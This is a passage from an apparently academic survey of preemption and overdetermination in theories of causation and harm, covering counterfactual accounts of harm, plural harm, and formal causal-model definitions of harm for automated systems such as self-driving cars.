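If we contrast each command with sending nothing, neither makes a difference, and the two have equal standing, as in overdetermination. If we contrast A's command with "stay open", it is a but-for cause, but B's is no longer a backup, because the safe would have stayed open despite B's command if A had sent that instead. Neither contrast gives both a cause and a backup ready to replace it.

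This does not settle the matter, because contrasting Suzy's throw with no throw doesn't single her out either. In that case, though, Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and whether something similar is true of B's command depends on how the safe works. Paul and Hall also classify at least some trumping cases as overdetermination in *Causation: A User's Guide* (2013). According to Bernstein, they and Hitchcock base this on the ambiguity of "complete".

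### Two formulas with the same values

Andreas and Günther have recently argued that the difficulty comes from the way causal models use equations. Their example is the officers, but the safe works in the same way. Let A and B be 1 if the corresponding remote control sends a lock command, and let L be 1 if the safe locks. The rule that A's command takes priority suggests the equation

L = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A)

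The safe locks if A sends a command, or if B does and A doesn't. The equation for this rule, L = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A), gives the same value as L = A ∨ B for every combination of A and B. Definitions like Halpern's use only these values, so they cannot distinguish trumping from symmetric overdetermination. The usual solutions add either a variable for whether an order is "effective" or an option to order a retreat. Andreas and Günther object that Schaffer's story mentions neither.

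They say that their own theory identifies the major as the only cause without such additions. The only other theory they know of that does this is J.L. Mackie's from 1965. In Mackie's theory, a cause is part of a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough for the effect. In the formula for the safe, B appears only alongside the absence of A's command. A did give a command, so that set of conditions was not present, and B's command is not a cause.

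However, we could also write

L = B ∨ (A ∧ ¬B)

The values here are the same again, but the same reasoning now makes B's command the only cause. We therefore need something other than the values to decide which formula to write. Andreas and Günther can point to the rule of rank in Schaffer's story, but that rule only determines whose order prevails when the two conflict, and in the story they agree. For the safe, we would have to look at the circuit or the program.

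### Preemption requires proof

Dyrkolbotn's principle of presumption applies when we lack this information. Under this principle, an event counts as a cause if it would become a but-for cause once we removed some of the known causes, unless there is evidence that it was blocked. That evidence has to be a variable in the model whose value would have been different in every case where the event became a but-for cause. For Billy's throw, the variable is whether his rock hit an intact bottle.

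The variable also must not be a cause of the outcome. Otherwise each of the two hunters could point to the other's bullet as proof that his own had been preempted, and neither would count as having killed the hiker.

Dyrkolbotn shows what goes wrong without this principle. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full lethal dose, and he dies. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, whether Jane counts as a cause of his death depends on what Julie could have done instead.

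- If Julie could have given him nothing, her dose is a but-for cause by itself, and Jane's is not even part of a cause.
- If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob would have died unless both women had given him less. The two doses together are then the cause, and Jane's is part of it.

The poison in Bob's body is the same in both cases. Jane also becomes part of a cause if we replace Julie with two people who each give him 99 per cent of a lethal dose, even though Jane's share of the total is smaller. Dyrkolbotn sees no evidence in any of these cases that something blocked Jane's poison, and so would always count her as a cause.

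The principle also casts doubt on one verdict about the officers. When the major could order a retreat, the sergeant's order was not a cause under the modified definition, even though no variable in that model showed that anything had blocked it. Halpern and Pearl's variable for an effective order would formally satisfy the principle, but it is evidence only if someone can check its value without first deciding whom the soldiers obeyed.

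Dyrkolbotn proposes the principle as a test for theories of causation, not as a rule of evidence. As a rule for courts, it would be harsh on defendants. A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm, but under this principle a defendant whose act would have been enough to cause the harm would have to prove that the act was blocked.

### Who locked the safe?

Suppose the safe is large enough to walk into, and a cashier who is inside at midnight suffocates. Two employees had each sent a lock command without checking the safe, and neither knew about the other's command. On Schaffer's view of trumping, only the first employee caused the death. Bernstein agrees if the circuit selected a command at six in the morning, but if it selected one at midnight, she also counts the second employee's command as a cause.

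This could decide whether the second employee has to pay, since Anglo-American courts hold both parties liable in cases of overdetermination but only the preempting party in cases of preemption. Schaffer argues that each person in an overdetermination case is individually responsible. He doubts that a judge would accept "I didn't do it" from either of two vandals whose rocks break a window together. Bernstein's middle category leaves open whether someone whose act is a lesser sort of cause should pay a smaller share of the damages.

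It is uncomfortable that so much depends on a detail of the circuit that the second employee knew nothing about. She did the same thing, just as carelessly, in either case. That may be a reason to base blame partly on conduct, but applying a rule based on who *caused* the death still requires knowing how the circuit worked.

An investigator can't tell from the log of commands whether the circuit chose early or late, because the same two entries appear in both cases. Sending different combinations of lock commands doesn't help either, since both designs lock the safe whenever at least one command arrives. A better test is to send both commands and erase the first one in the afternoon. If the safe stays open at midnight, the circuit had deleted the second command, and only the first employee locked the cashier in. If the safe locks, the second command could have been active all day or switched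 off and held in reserve, and the investigator would have to read the program or trace the wiring to find out which.

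## A heart attack and a cannonball: preemption in definitions of harm

Either of the employees who sent a lock command could say that she did the cashier no harm, because the cashier would have suffocated even without her command. She would be right under a popular definition of harm, the *counterfactual comparative account*. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it, and the size of the harm is how much better off they would have been. This applies the but-for test to a person's well-being, so a backup can defeat it in the same way.

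Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, attributes the account's popularity to its intuitive appeal, how much it explains and the objections its rivals face. The account explains why a painless death can be a terrible harm, since the dead person loses the life he would have had. It also covers harms that leave people as they were. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott 2015) gives the example of someone who stops a surgeon from curing a blind patient. The patient sees no less than before but is worse off than he would have been. Supporters also like the account because it seems to need no particular theory of well-being, although De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that this neutrality is an illusion.

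The account is about *overall* harm. In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme describes a student whose painful vaccination keeps her from falling ill. The injection harms her in one respect but benefits her overall, because she would have been worse off without it.

### Batman and Phil

The philosopher Ben Bradley objected to the counterfactual account with a story about Batman, which Hanna (2015) retells and tries to answer in *Harm*. Batman has a fatal heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Without the heart attack he would have lived only a moment longer, so on that account it did him practically no harm. This is late preemption because the cannonball is already on its way when Batman dies, and only his death stops it from killing him.

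In another case, from Alastair Norcross, Bobby Knight gets angry with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight has been learning to manage his anger, and if he had not used what he had learned, he would have dismembered Phil instead. The account implies that Knight benefited Phil by choking him. Bradley objected that, on this view, a man could turn his attacks into benefits just by becoming someone who would otherwise do much worse.

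Knight's case is closest to early preemption, because the worse attack never begins. But unlike in the case of the two assassins, the backup is another act by the same person, and it would have led to a worse outcome rather than the same one. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg mention a doubt about whether a similar case of theirs is preemption, since neither of two potential causes stops the other from producing the same effect. They reply that it is a counterexample to the account whatever we call it. The but-for test of *causation* has no difficulty with Knight. In Norcross's version he partly crushes the victim's windpipe, and that injury would presumably not have occurred without the choking. The account goes wrong only when it compares Phil's total well-being with and without the attack.

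This kind of mistake would make a no-harm rule perverse. Johansson and Risberg describe a case in which Batman can press any one of four buttons on a board.

| Button | Result for Batman | What he would have pressed otherwise | Harm on the counterfactual account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Very well off | Not specified | – |
| B2 | Slightly less well off | B1 | Yes |
| B3 | Very badly off | B4 | No |
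| B4 | Even worse off | Not specified | – |

A rule against harming himself would forbid B2 and allow B3.

Unlike Batman's heart attack and Knight's attack, the safe can serve as an example of trumping if we suppose that both commands run to completion and only the first one counts. The assassins are a case of early preemption in which the backup is another person. A repaired definition of harm should give the right answer in all four cases.

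### Harm in one respect

Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, replied that events like the heart attack are harmful in some respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm, but not overall. Hanna accepts this reply with one qualification about pain. He starts from an earlier list of Bradley's, on which an event does a person pro tanto harm if

- it is bad for the person in itself,
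- it brings about something that is bad for the person in itself, or
- it prevents something that is good for the person in itself.

The heart attack is on the list if it hurts. But it also seems to harm Batman by killing him, and the list does not cover that harm, because the cannonball would have deprived him of the rest of his life anyway. Hanna therefore suggests adding events that belong to a group whose members together meet one of these conditions. The heart attack and the cannonball together deprive Batman of his future, so the heart attack does pro tanto harm.

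The cannonball then does pro tanto harm too, even though it hits a dead body if it hits anything. If the heart attack was painless, the revised list doesn't distinguish it from the cannonball. It doesn't distinguish between the two lock commands either. With the addition, we can conclude that something in the group was harmful, but not which event did the harm.

Hanna thinks it is right to deny that the heart attack was harmful overall. If Batman had known that he was about to die either way, he would have had no reason to care whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him, except that one might hurt more. Bradley concedes that this argument has some force. It is sensible as advice to Batman about what to hope for, but harder to accept if a poisoner stopped his heart. Hanna gives the same answer when one person's free act preempts another's, so on this view the poisoner, the first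 assassin and the first employee would have done no overall harm.

### Choosing a different comparison

Hanna does think that Knight harmed Phil overall, provided that Knight was in control of himself, so he uses a different comparison for free acts. A free act harms someone overall if that person would have been better off had the agent not freely performed any act *of that type*. The type depends on the agent's *fundamental* intention. Knight intended both to hurt Phil and to restrain himself, but only the intention to hurt explains both what he did and what he would otherwise have done. Phil would have been fine if Knight had not tried to hurt him at all, so the choking harmed him overall.

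A fundamental intention can be hard to identify. Hanna considers a version in which Knight kicks Phil because only this will make Knight feel sorry enough not to steal Phil's savings. The kick and the theft seem to have different aims. Hanna answers that either Knight can't control himself, in which case the kick is a benefit, or his fundamental intention is to steal from Phil *or* kick him. But if intentions can be combined like this, a defender could find a suitable one for almost any example.

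Immerman makes a more direct objection. Suppose that if Knight had not wanted to hurt Phil, he would have hit Phil with a baseball bat in the deluded belief that this would make him a better person, leaving Phil even worse off. Knight would then have had a different intention, so on Hanna's account the choking did no harm. Immerman proposes instead that you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. Phil would have been better off if Knight had left him alone, whatever else Knight might have done.

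This "worse than nothing" account also avoids counting some harmless acts as harmful. Immerman imagines cheering up a sad friend with kind words when he would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which she would have enjoyed more. The kind words harmed her on the standard account but not on Immerman's, because she would have been sadder if he had done nothing.

Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the account fails when an agent does several things at once. In an invented example, a nurse gives a patient a life-saving injection with one hand and spitefully pinches him with the other. If she had done nothing, he would have died, so the pinch did not leave him worse off than he would have been then.

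Backups provided by other people are a further problem for comparing an act with doing nothing. In Immerman's example, a rescuer pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a drunk driver and dislocates her shoulder. She would have died if the rescuer had done nothing, so the comparison implies that the rescuer benefited her, which is clearly right. But if the first assassin had done nothing, the second would have shot the dictator, and if the first employee had done nothing, the second command would have locked the safe. The same comparison therefore implies that neither the first assassin nor the first employee did any harm.

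*Contrastive* accounts let the comparison vary. In Northcott's definition, c and e are the actual cause and effect, and c\* and e\* are the alternatives we have in mind. A person is harmed if c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*, and e leaves that person worse off than e\* would have. Choking Phil harms him compared with leaving him alone, but not compared with dismembering him. Likewise, the first lock command harms the cashier compared with "stay open", but not compared with no command.

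The drawback is that almost any act is harmful compared with something. Immerman points out that giving a needy person a hundred dollars is a harm compared with giving two hundred. Norcross thinks that context determines the right comparison, and accepts a radical conclusion. *Some Acts Really Harm* summarises this conclusion as the view that in essence no acts really harm, and defends the standard account against it.

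Johansson and Risberg also find a technical fault in the most natural contrastive definition. Suppose Batman gives Robin a very good set of one golf club, when he could have given him nothing or an excellent set of two. Giving Robin the very good set rather than nothing causes him to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number. If the closest situation in which he owns an even number is the one where he gets the excellent set, the definition implies that the gift harms him *compared with getting nothing*. A defender could avoid this by requiring c\* and e\* to belong to the same imagined situation, in which Robin gets no clubs.

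That requirement would not help with Batman's own case, because the cannonball still arrives if we contrast the heart attack with a healthy heart. Northcott admits that counterfactual theories are not yet "out of the woods" but argues that people's judgements about preemption are too unstable to refute them. He cites a case of Matthew Hanser's in which thugs arrive to break a shopkeeper's legs and find a loan shark already doing it. People say that the loan shark harms the shopkeeper, but they do not say that the hotel guest who returned his coupon harms the new guest, even if the free drink makes the new guest ill. Northcott thinks the two cases have the same structure. But people are not confused about the loan shark, so a definition on which he does no harm has a problem regardless of how people judge the coupon case.

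Thieme tries to find the right comparison without leaving it to context. In one example, Arya is ill and must take one of three drugs. Drug A is red and would cure her. Drugs B and C are blue. B would leave her with a life not worth living, and C would be even worse. She takes B because she likes blue, and if she hadn't taken B, she would have taken C.

| Act we evaluate | What Arya would otherwise have done | Standard account |
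|---|---|---|
| Taking B | Taken C and been worse off | Benefit |
| Taking a blue drug | Taken A and recovered | Harm |

Both rows describe what she did. Thieme blames the conflict on *omnism*, his term for the assumption that we can evaluate every act directly by comparing it with its absence. On his *question-centred account*, a situation raises questions about what is good for the person, and only some alternatives bear directly on them. For Arya, the relevant choice is between red and blue. In a case like Knight's, where Jill punches Jack but would otherwise have shot him, the relevant choice is between attacking him and leaving him alone.

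Fred Feldman had earlier suggested distinguishing descriptions this way. Immerman objected that on Feldman's view Knight's *attacking* Phil is harmful but his *choking* Phil is not, although the choking seems harmful too. Thieme gives some alternatives priority, and can therefore treat the punch as a way of making the wrong choice rather than a benefit.

This works when one person controls both the act and the backup. It also covers Thieme's example of Al Capone, who shoots a rival and blows him up at the same moment, because Capone could have done neither. It doesn't cover the first assassin, because the dictator dies even if she leaves him alone, however we describe her alternatives. Nor does it cover Batman's heart attack, which nobody chose. Thieme says that a full theory should also cover events and collective acts. Considering the assassins' acts collectively would help, since the dictator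 would have lived if both had left him alone.

### Several events harming together

Neil Feit, following a suggestion by Derek Parfit, keeps the standard account for single events and adds *plural harm*, which several events do together without each doing it separately. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, begin with a simple version. A group of events harms someone if

- the person would have been better off if none of them had occurred, and
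- this is not true of any smaller group within it.

Without the second condition, a blackbird that happened to be singing could count as part of the group that killed someone. The minimality condition in Halpern's definition serves the same purpose as this second condition.

On the simple version, when two people shoot a victim at the same moment, the shots together harm him. It gives a similar answer for the heart attack and the cannonball, and for the two lock commands. In the assassins case, the second assassin never fired, so the group of events has to consist of the two assassins' taking aim. In Knight's case, the dismemberment never happened, so there is no second event to add, and Hanna reports that on Feit's account the choking still benefits Phil.

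The more serious difficulty is that the group includes the backup. In an example from Carlson and colleagues, X shoots Z dead and Y then fires into the body. If X had not fired, Y would have killed Z. The two shots together meet both conditions, so they harm Z together, although Z was dead before Y fired. An act can therefore belong to a harmful group without doing any harm itself. Halpern's definition can distinguish the two shots by holding fixed that Y's bullet did not hit a living man, but plural harm holds nothing fixed. If a court held every member of the group liable, Y would be liable for a killing in which he played no part.

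Feit's own version counts more groups as harmful than the simple version does. Suppose that three people shoot and any two of the bullets would be fatal. The simple version counts each of the three pairs of shots as harmful, but not all three shots together. Feit wants to include all three, so he also counts any combination of harmful groups. Carlson and colleagues show that this leads to a contradiction, using the case of a man who takes two painkillers for a headache. One would have been enough, and the second gives him heartburn. He would have taken either pill without the other.

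| Pills taken | Effect | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| None | Headache | 0 |
| One | No headache, no heartburn | 10 |
| Two | No headache, some heartburn | 8 |

Each pill harms him, because without it he would have been at 10 instead of 8, so on Feit's version the two pills harm him together. But with neither pill he would have been at 0, and neither is a benefit by itself, so they also benefit him together. Nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall to the same person. Feit also has a version that combines only equally large harms, and Magnus Jedenheim Edling has proposed another, but both give the same result here.

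Returning to the simple version avoids the contradiction but creates another odd result. Two people inject a victim with different substances that are harmless separately but deadly in combination. Each injection is a but-for cause of his death and so harms him by itself. The pair is then not the smallest harmful group, so the two injections do not harm him together. Carlson and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of plural harm. But it matters less in practice than the shot into the corpse, because both injectors still count as having harmed the victim.

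### Causing a bad state

In their basic form, causal accounts define harming people as *causing* them to be in a bad state. They do not compare life with the event to life without it. *What it means for an event to harm* defends one version and describes the general approach as a popular alternative to the counterfactual account.

Knight choked Phil and caused his injuries, so he harmed him, and the definition of harm needs no repair. The heart attack harmed Batman because it killed him. The cannonball did not kill him, so it did not harm him. But this account needs a theory of causation that can handle preemption, and using the but-for test to identify causes would bring the original problem back. With Halpern's definition, the account can deal with the assassins and Batman, but its answer about the safe depends on which commands and variables the model contains. Judith Jarvis Thomson leaves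 causation to intuition in her definition. Northcott objects that this avoids preemption without explaining it, and leaves it mysterious why counterfactuals matter to harm at all.

It is also difficult to say what a bad state is. Johansson and Risberg consider several proposals.

- If the state must be bad in itself, a painless killing is harmless, since being dead is not usually thought to be bad in itself.
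- If the state must be worse than the person's earlier state, it is harmless to give a recovering child a drug that makes his symptoms permanent.
- If the person must be better off *not* being in the state, then Batman harms Robin by giving him the very good golf clubs when he would otherwise have given him the excellent ones.

The third proposal is perhaps the most promising, but the backup cause still creates a problem for it. The heart attack causes Batman to be dead at noon. If he had not been dead at noon, the cannonball would have killed him a moment later, so he would hardly have been better off. The heart attack also causes him to be dead the next day, and if he had not been dead then, he would have been much better off. The result therefore depends on which of these states we choose.

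Some harms may not involve causation. If Batman feels pain when certain nerve fibres are stimulated, the pain may consist in the stimulation rather than be caused by it. Philosophers call this relation *grounding*. Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, also gives grounding a central role and argues that no version of the counterfactual account can handle the cases once grounding is considered.

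Johansson and Risberg themselves propose that to harm someone is to affect that person's well-being adversely. They compare this to a stock market crash, which can damage the economy even if something equally bad would have happened without it. Their account gives plausible answers about Knight and Batman, but they do not analyse what "adversely affect" means, so someone who is unsure which command killed the cashier will be equally unsure which one adversely affected the cashier's well-being. The lack of an analysis is a greater drawback in a formal definition of harm written for machines, because a program must be able to apply the definition.

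### Why the repairs keep failing

In *The preemption problem*, Johansson and Risberg (2019) argued that none of the existing attempts to save the counterfactual account works. Immerman quotes their conclusion that the problem "appears to reoccur in a systematic way", even in versions designed to avoid it. Johansson and Risberg took this as a reason to abandon the account, though not as proof that it is false. Bradley went further and recommended that moral theorists stop using the concept of harm.

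We should expect the problem to return, because a critic can always add another threat to the imagined situation that a counterfactual account uses. Every such account judges harm by whether the person would have been better off in that situation. Immerman used the baseball bat to make this objection to Hanna's account, and a threat from another person raises it against Immerman's own. A definition could exclude all such threats only by specifying which of them were mere backups, and theories of causation were trying to solve that same problem.

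Carlson and colleagues conclude that negatively affecting someone cannot be captured "in purely counterfactual terms". This is too strong if "counterfactual terms" include the methods used for the two rocks. Halpern's definition is also counterfactual, and it distinguishes Suzy from Billy by holding a fact fixed, which the definitions of harm above do not do. We could borrow this idea and say that an act harms someone if they would have been better off had the act not occurred and the backup still not taken effect. Batman would have lived if he had not had the heart attack and the cannonball had still failed to kill him. Phil would have been unhurt if Knight had neither choked nor dismembered him.

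However, the same definition condemns Immerman's rescuer.

| Situation | Phil | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Choked | Shoulder dislocated |
| Without the act | Dismembered | Killed by the driver |
| Without the act, greater threat held off | Unhurt | Unhurt |

In both columns the act causes a smaller injury and prevents a greater one, so a definition based only on this pattern cannot imply that Knight did harm overall and the rescuer did not. The two bodyguards raised the same kind of difficulty for definitions of causation. Knight differs from the rescuer because he was himself the greater threat and could have left Phil alone. Immerman's account uses this difference, but as a result it cannot handle the case of the assassins.

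### Ordinary victims

Most of this debate is about unusual cases, and Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, thinks objections based on them have limited force. He argues that counterfactual accounts get most *standard* cases wrong. When someone suffers an ordinary harm, he says, it is usually neither true that they would have been better off without it nor true that they would not have been. An account that requires the first to be true therefore fails to count them as harmed.

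Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, raise a related worry based on physics. If chance governs physical processes, a man whose leg was broken this morning might otherwise have had a pleasant day, but he might also have died in a freak accident. They argue that, on the standard approach to counterfactuals, the value of any event for a person therefore ranges indeterminately from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Avoiding this requires a theory of counterfactuals that lets us ignore untypical possibilities, and they think the account faces a dilemma between the two approaches.

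If Wingårdh is right, his objection also affects the preemption cases. Bradley and Norcross stipulate that the cannonball would have killed Batman and that Knight would have dismembered Phil. In a real attack, there may be no such fact to support the attacker's claim that his victim would have suffered anyway, or the victim's claim that he would have been better off.

A definition of harm can rely on what would *probably* have happened, as Hanna suggests for free choices, but this does not solve the problem of preemption. The man with the broken leg would very probably have had a better day without the injury, and most courts would ask him to prove only that. But the cannonball would very probably have killed Batman, so the definition still implies that the heart attack did him almost no harm.

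## A robbery and a self-driving car: two formal definitions of harm for machines

In 2022, two groups of researchers used causal models to write definitions of harm that an automated system could apply, and each group then criticised the other's definition. One definition keeps the but-for comparison but lets its user exclude some of an act's effects. The other replaces the but-for test with Halpern's modified definition of a cause.

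### Harm compared with a default action

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80 per cent survive. But nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, while half of those killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated. Survival rates don't show this difference, because it depends on what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

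Their formula measures it in three steps. We take the actual outcome, work out how well off the person would have been if the agent had taken some *default action*, and count the shortfall, if there is one. In symbols, the harm done by action a is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action, x is the circumstances that the action cannot affect, y is the actual outcome, and U is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have produced, with each outcome weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" turns negative differences into zero, so a person who would have been worse off under the default suffers no harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default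 is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

The default need not be doing nothing. For a drug it might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be the standard treatment. The choice of default also separates harming people from failing to help them. If Alice decides not to give Bob golf clubs, she does him no harm, because not giving them away is the obvious default. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

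An agent can use the formula to plan by maximising utility minus λ times harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. Richens and colleagues tried this on a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. Choosing a dose below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the effect by only 2 per cent. They also proved that, under mild conditions, no score based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can replace the causal model. For any such score, the link between actions and outcomes could change in a way that makes an agent maximising the score do needless harm, even after retraining.

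However, the formula still compares the outcome with and without the act, so a backup can defeat it.

### Alice, Eve and the golf clubs

Suppose that Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and that Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Let A be 1 if Alice robs him, E be 1 if Eve does, and B be 1 if Bob still has his clubs. The equations are

E = 1 − A
B = 1 − (A ∨ E)

Bob's utility is equal to B, and the default is that Alice does not rob him.

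| Calculation | A | E | B | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Default action, all effects included | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Default action, path through Eve blocked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second row gives the *total* harm, which is 0 because Eve would have taken the clubs if Alice had not. The third row gives a *path-specific* harm. Alice's action affects Bob both directly and through Eve. To block the path through Eve, we work out what Eve does as if Alice had still robbed Bob, and everything else as if she had not. Eve then stays away, and Bob keeps his clubs. In general, the user chooses a set of arrows in the causal model. Each variable responds to the default action along those arrows and to the actual facts along all the others, and the same formula gives the harm.

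Richens and colleagues justify the blocking by noting that the robbery both deprived Bob of his clubs and stopped Eve from doing something equally bad. They think people who say Alice harmed Bob are talking only about the first effect.

The equations do not quite match the story. "A moment later" suggests that Eve is already on her way and finds the clubs gone, which would be late preemption. But E = 1 − A means only that Eve doesn't rob Bob if Alice does, and the two equations have the same form as those for the assassins. They fit equally well with a story in which Eve sees Alice and goes home, which would be early preemption.

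A second model separates what each thief decides from what she manages to do, and puts the robberies in order of time. We can write it by letting A and E stand for the decisions, with E = 1 whatever Alice does, and RA and RE for the robberies themselves:

RA = A
RE = E ∧ ¬RA
B = ¬(RA ∨ RE)

Now Eve always sets out to rob Bob, and she fails only if he has already lost his clubs. The equations are the same as those for Suzy and Billy. If we block the arrow from RA to RE, Eve still fails when Alice does not rob Bob, so he keeps his clubs and the harm is again 1.

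The second model gives the same verdict but shows where the backup stopped. As with Billy's rock, we now have to imagine that Eve reaches the clubs and somehow fails to take them. The reason for blocking the path is less clear than in the first model. Richens and colleagues suggest blocking paths that run through other agents' behaviour when we want to know how harmful an act is in itself. But in the second model Alice only removes what Eve came for, without changing Eve's decision. A justification for blocking the path in this case would also have to apply to backups that are not agents, such as the cannonball that would have killed Batman.

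### When the backup would have been worse

The user also has to decide when to block a path. Richens and colleagues compare two stories. In one, Bob has two dollars, and Alice steals one before Eve can steal both, which prevents Eve from robbing him. In the other, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to save him, so she shoots him, and he dies painlessly. If we score Bob's best outcome as 2, his actual one as 1 and the worst as 0, both stories have the same equations and numbers.

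| Situation | Bob's score | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | – |
| Alice does not act, all effects included | 0 | 0 |
| Alice does not act, Eve's act held off | 2 | 1 |

They judge that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him, so they use the path-specific harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting. They count the effect through Eve in the shooting because what Eve would otherwise have done was Alice's reason for shooting Bob. They conclude that "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until it is stated as a *harm query*, which specifies a model, a utility function, a default action and, if necessary, a set of paths.

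The two stories repeat the contrast between Knight, who choked Phil instead of dismembering him, and the rescuer who dislocated a pedestrian's shoulder. A harm query can distinguish such cases, but only because the person who picks the paths has already judged the cases. An automated system would need a rule for picking the paths. A rule based on the agent's reasons might work for Alice, but it would make the amount of harm depend on the agent's purposes, which are often harder to establish than the agent's actions.

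### Falling below a default utility

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) wanted a single definition for every case. They used one outcome variable, O, to represent everything that matters to the person. A function u gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and a *default utility*, d, sets the level below which an outcome can count as harm.

They also make Halpern's definition contrastive. Doing x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if switching to x′ would lead to o′, with other facts held at their actual values where necessary. An act X = x *harms* a person if there is an alternative x′ for which the actual outcome o meets two conditions.

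- H1: u(O = o) < d. The outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: Doing x rather than x′ causes o rather than some o′ for which u(O = o′) > u(O = o). The act causes this outcome instead of a better one.

The act *strictly harms* the person if the same alternative also meets a third condition.

- H3: u(O = o) ≤ u(O = o″), where o″ is what the alternative would have led to with nothing held fixed. In other words, the alternative would not really have left the person worse off.

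H2 deals with backups. In the robbery, we hold fixed that Eve does not take the clubs, so Bob would have kept them if Alice had left him alone. If the default is that he keeps his clubs, Alice harmed him. She also strictly harmed him, because losing the clubs to Eve would have been no worse than losing them to Alice. Under this definition, a backup that would have done equal damage is therefore no excuse, but one that would have done more damage can reduce strict harm to harm.

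The default utility serves the same purpose as the default action in Richens and colleagues' definition. If a customer leaves no tip, the waiter is worse off than he would have been with one. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, a reasonable default is receiving a tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is not receiving one, so H1 fails and there is no harm. Only the default differs between the two cases; the equations and utilities are the same. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They think people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia are disagreeing about the default, and they see it as an advantage that their definition makes this explicit.

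### The car and the fence

Their main example is an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The autonomous car could alert its driver, Bob, but the system allows drivers ten seconds to react, and the collision is eight seconds away. It steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely.

Suppose first that the manufacturer has given the system only two options, hitting the fence (F = 1) or not intervening (F = 0). C is 1 if there is a stationary car, FH is 1 if Bob's car hits the fence, and CH is 1 if it hits the stationary car. The equations are

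F = C
FH = F
CH = C ∧ ¬FH

The outcome O is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car, and 1 if it hits neither. Bob's utility equals O.

| Intervention | FH | CH | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F ← 0, with CH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let the default utility be 1, the utility of a driver who is not injured. H1 holds because Bob's utility of 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because of the third row, in which Bob's car hits neither the fence nor the stationary car and he is unhurt. The system therefore harmed Bob. The harm was not strict, however, because H3 fails: the second row shows that Bob's utility would have been 0 if the system had not intervened, and 0.5 is greater than 0. The manufacturer can accept that its policy harmed Bob and argue that it was justified.

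Bob, however, says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back, and nobody would have been hurt. We represent his claim by letting F = 2 stand for alerting him, which results in O = 1. Hitting the fence rather than alerting Bob is a but-for cause of his injury, so this time no fact has to be held fixed. H3 also holds, because 0.5 is less than 1, and the system therefore strictly harmed him.

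So the manufacturer and Bob can apply the same definition and still disagree about strict harm. Part of their disagreement is factual, since Bob would have had to react faster than the system assumes drivers can. The other part is about which options belong in the model. If we include only what the software can do, a manufacturer could avoid a finding of strict harm by removing the option to alert the driver. A court could prevent this by applying the definition to the decision to leave out that option, with a system that alerts drivers as the alternative.

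Philosophers disagree about such cases too. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg judged that an almost identical example involved no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) explicitly disagree with them in the longer journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

Their treatment of another rescue makes the verdict on the car look less secure. Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast-moving river. If Veronica could have saved her without breaking it, whether she harmed Betty depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues think we could defend setting it at the utility of drowning, because Betty would have cared only about getting out alive. But Bob was also in serious danger, and the same reasoning would set his default at the utility of hitting the stationary car. H1 would then fail, and the system would not have harmed him. With a lower default for people in danger, the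 definition can imply that almost anyone who leaves them slightly better off than the danger would have did no harm, but without one, it implies that many rescuers cause harm.

### A drone and two camps

Beckers and colleagues also describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp without knowing which of two neighboring camps it is. Civilian refugees live in one, and the other belongs to rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone considers only the refugees' expected utility, so it drops the bomb and hits the refugees' camp.

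The refugees would have died without the bomb, so the bombing fails the but-for test. Beckers and colleagues classify this as late preemption and say that the drone intuitively harmed the refugees. Their definition gives this result if we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill anyone. The harm is strict because the rebels' attack would have been no worse than the bombing.

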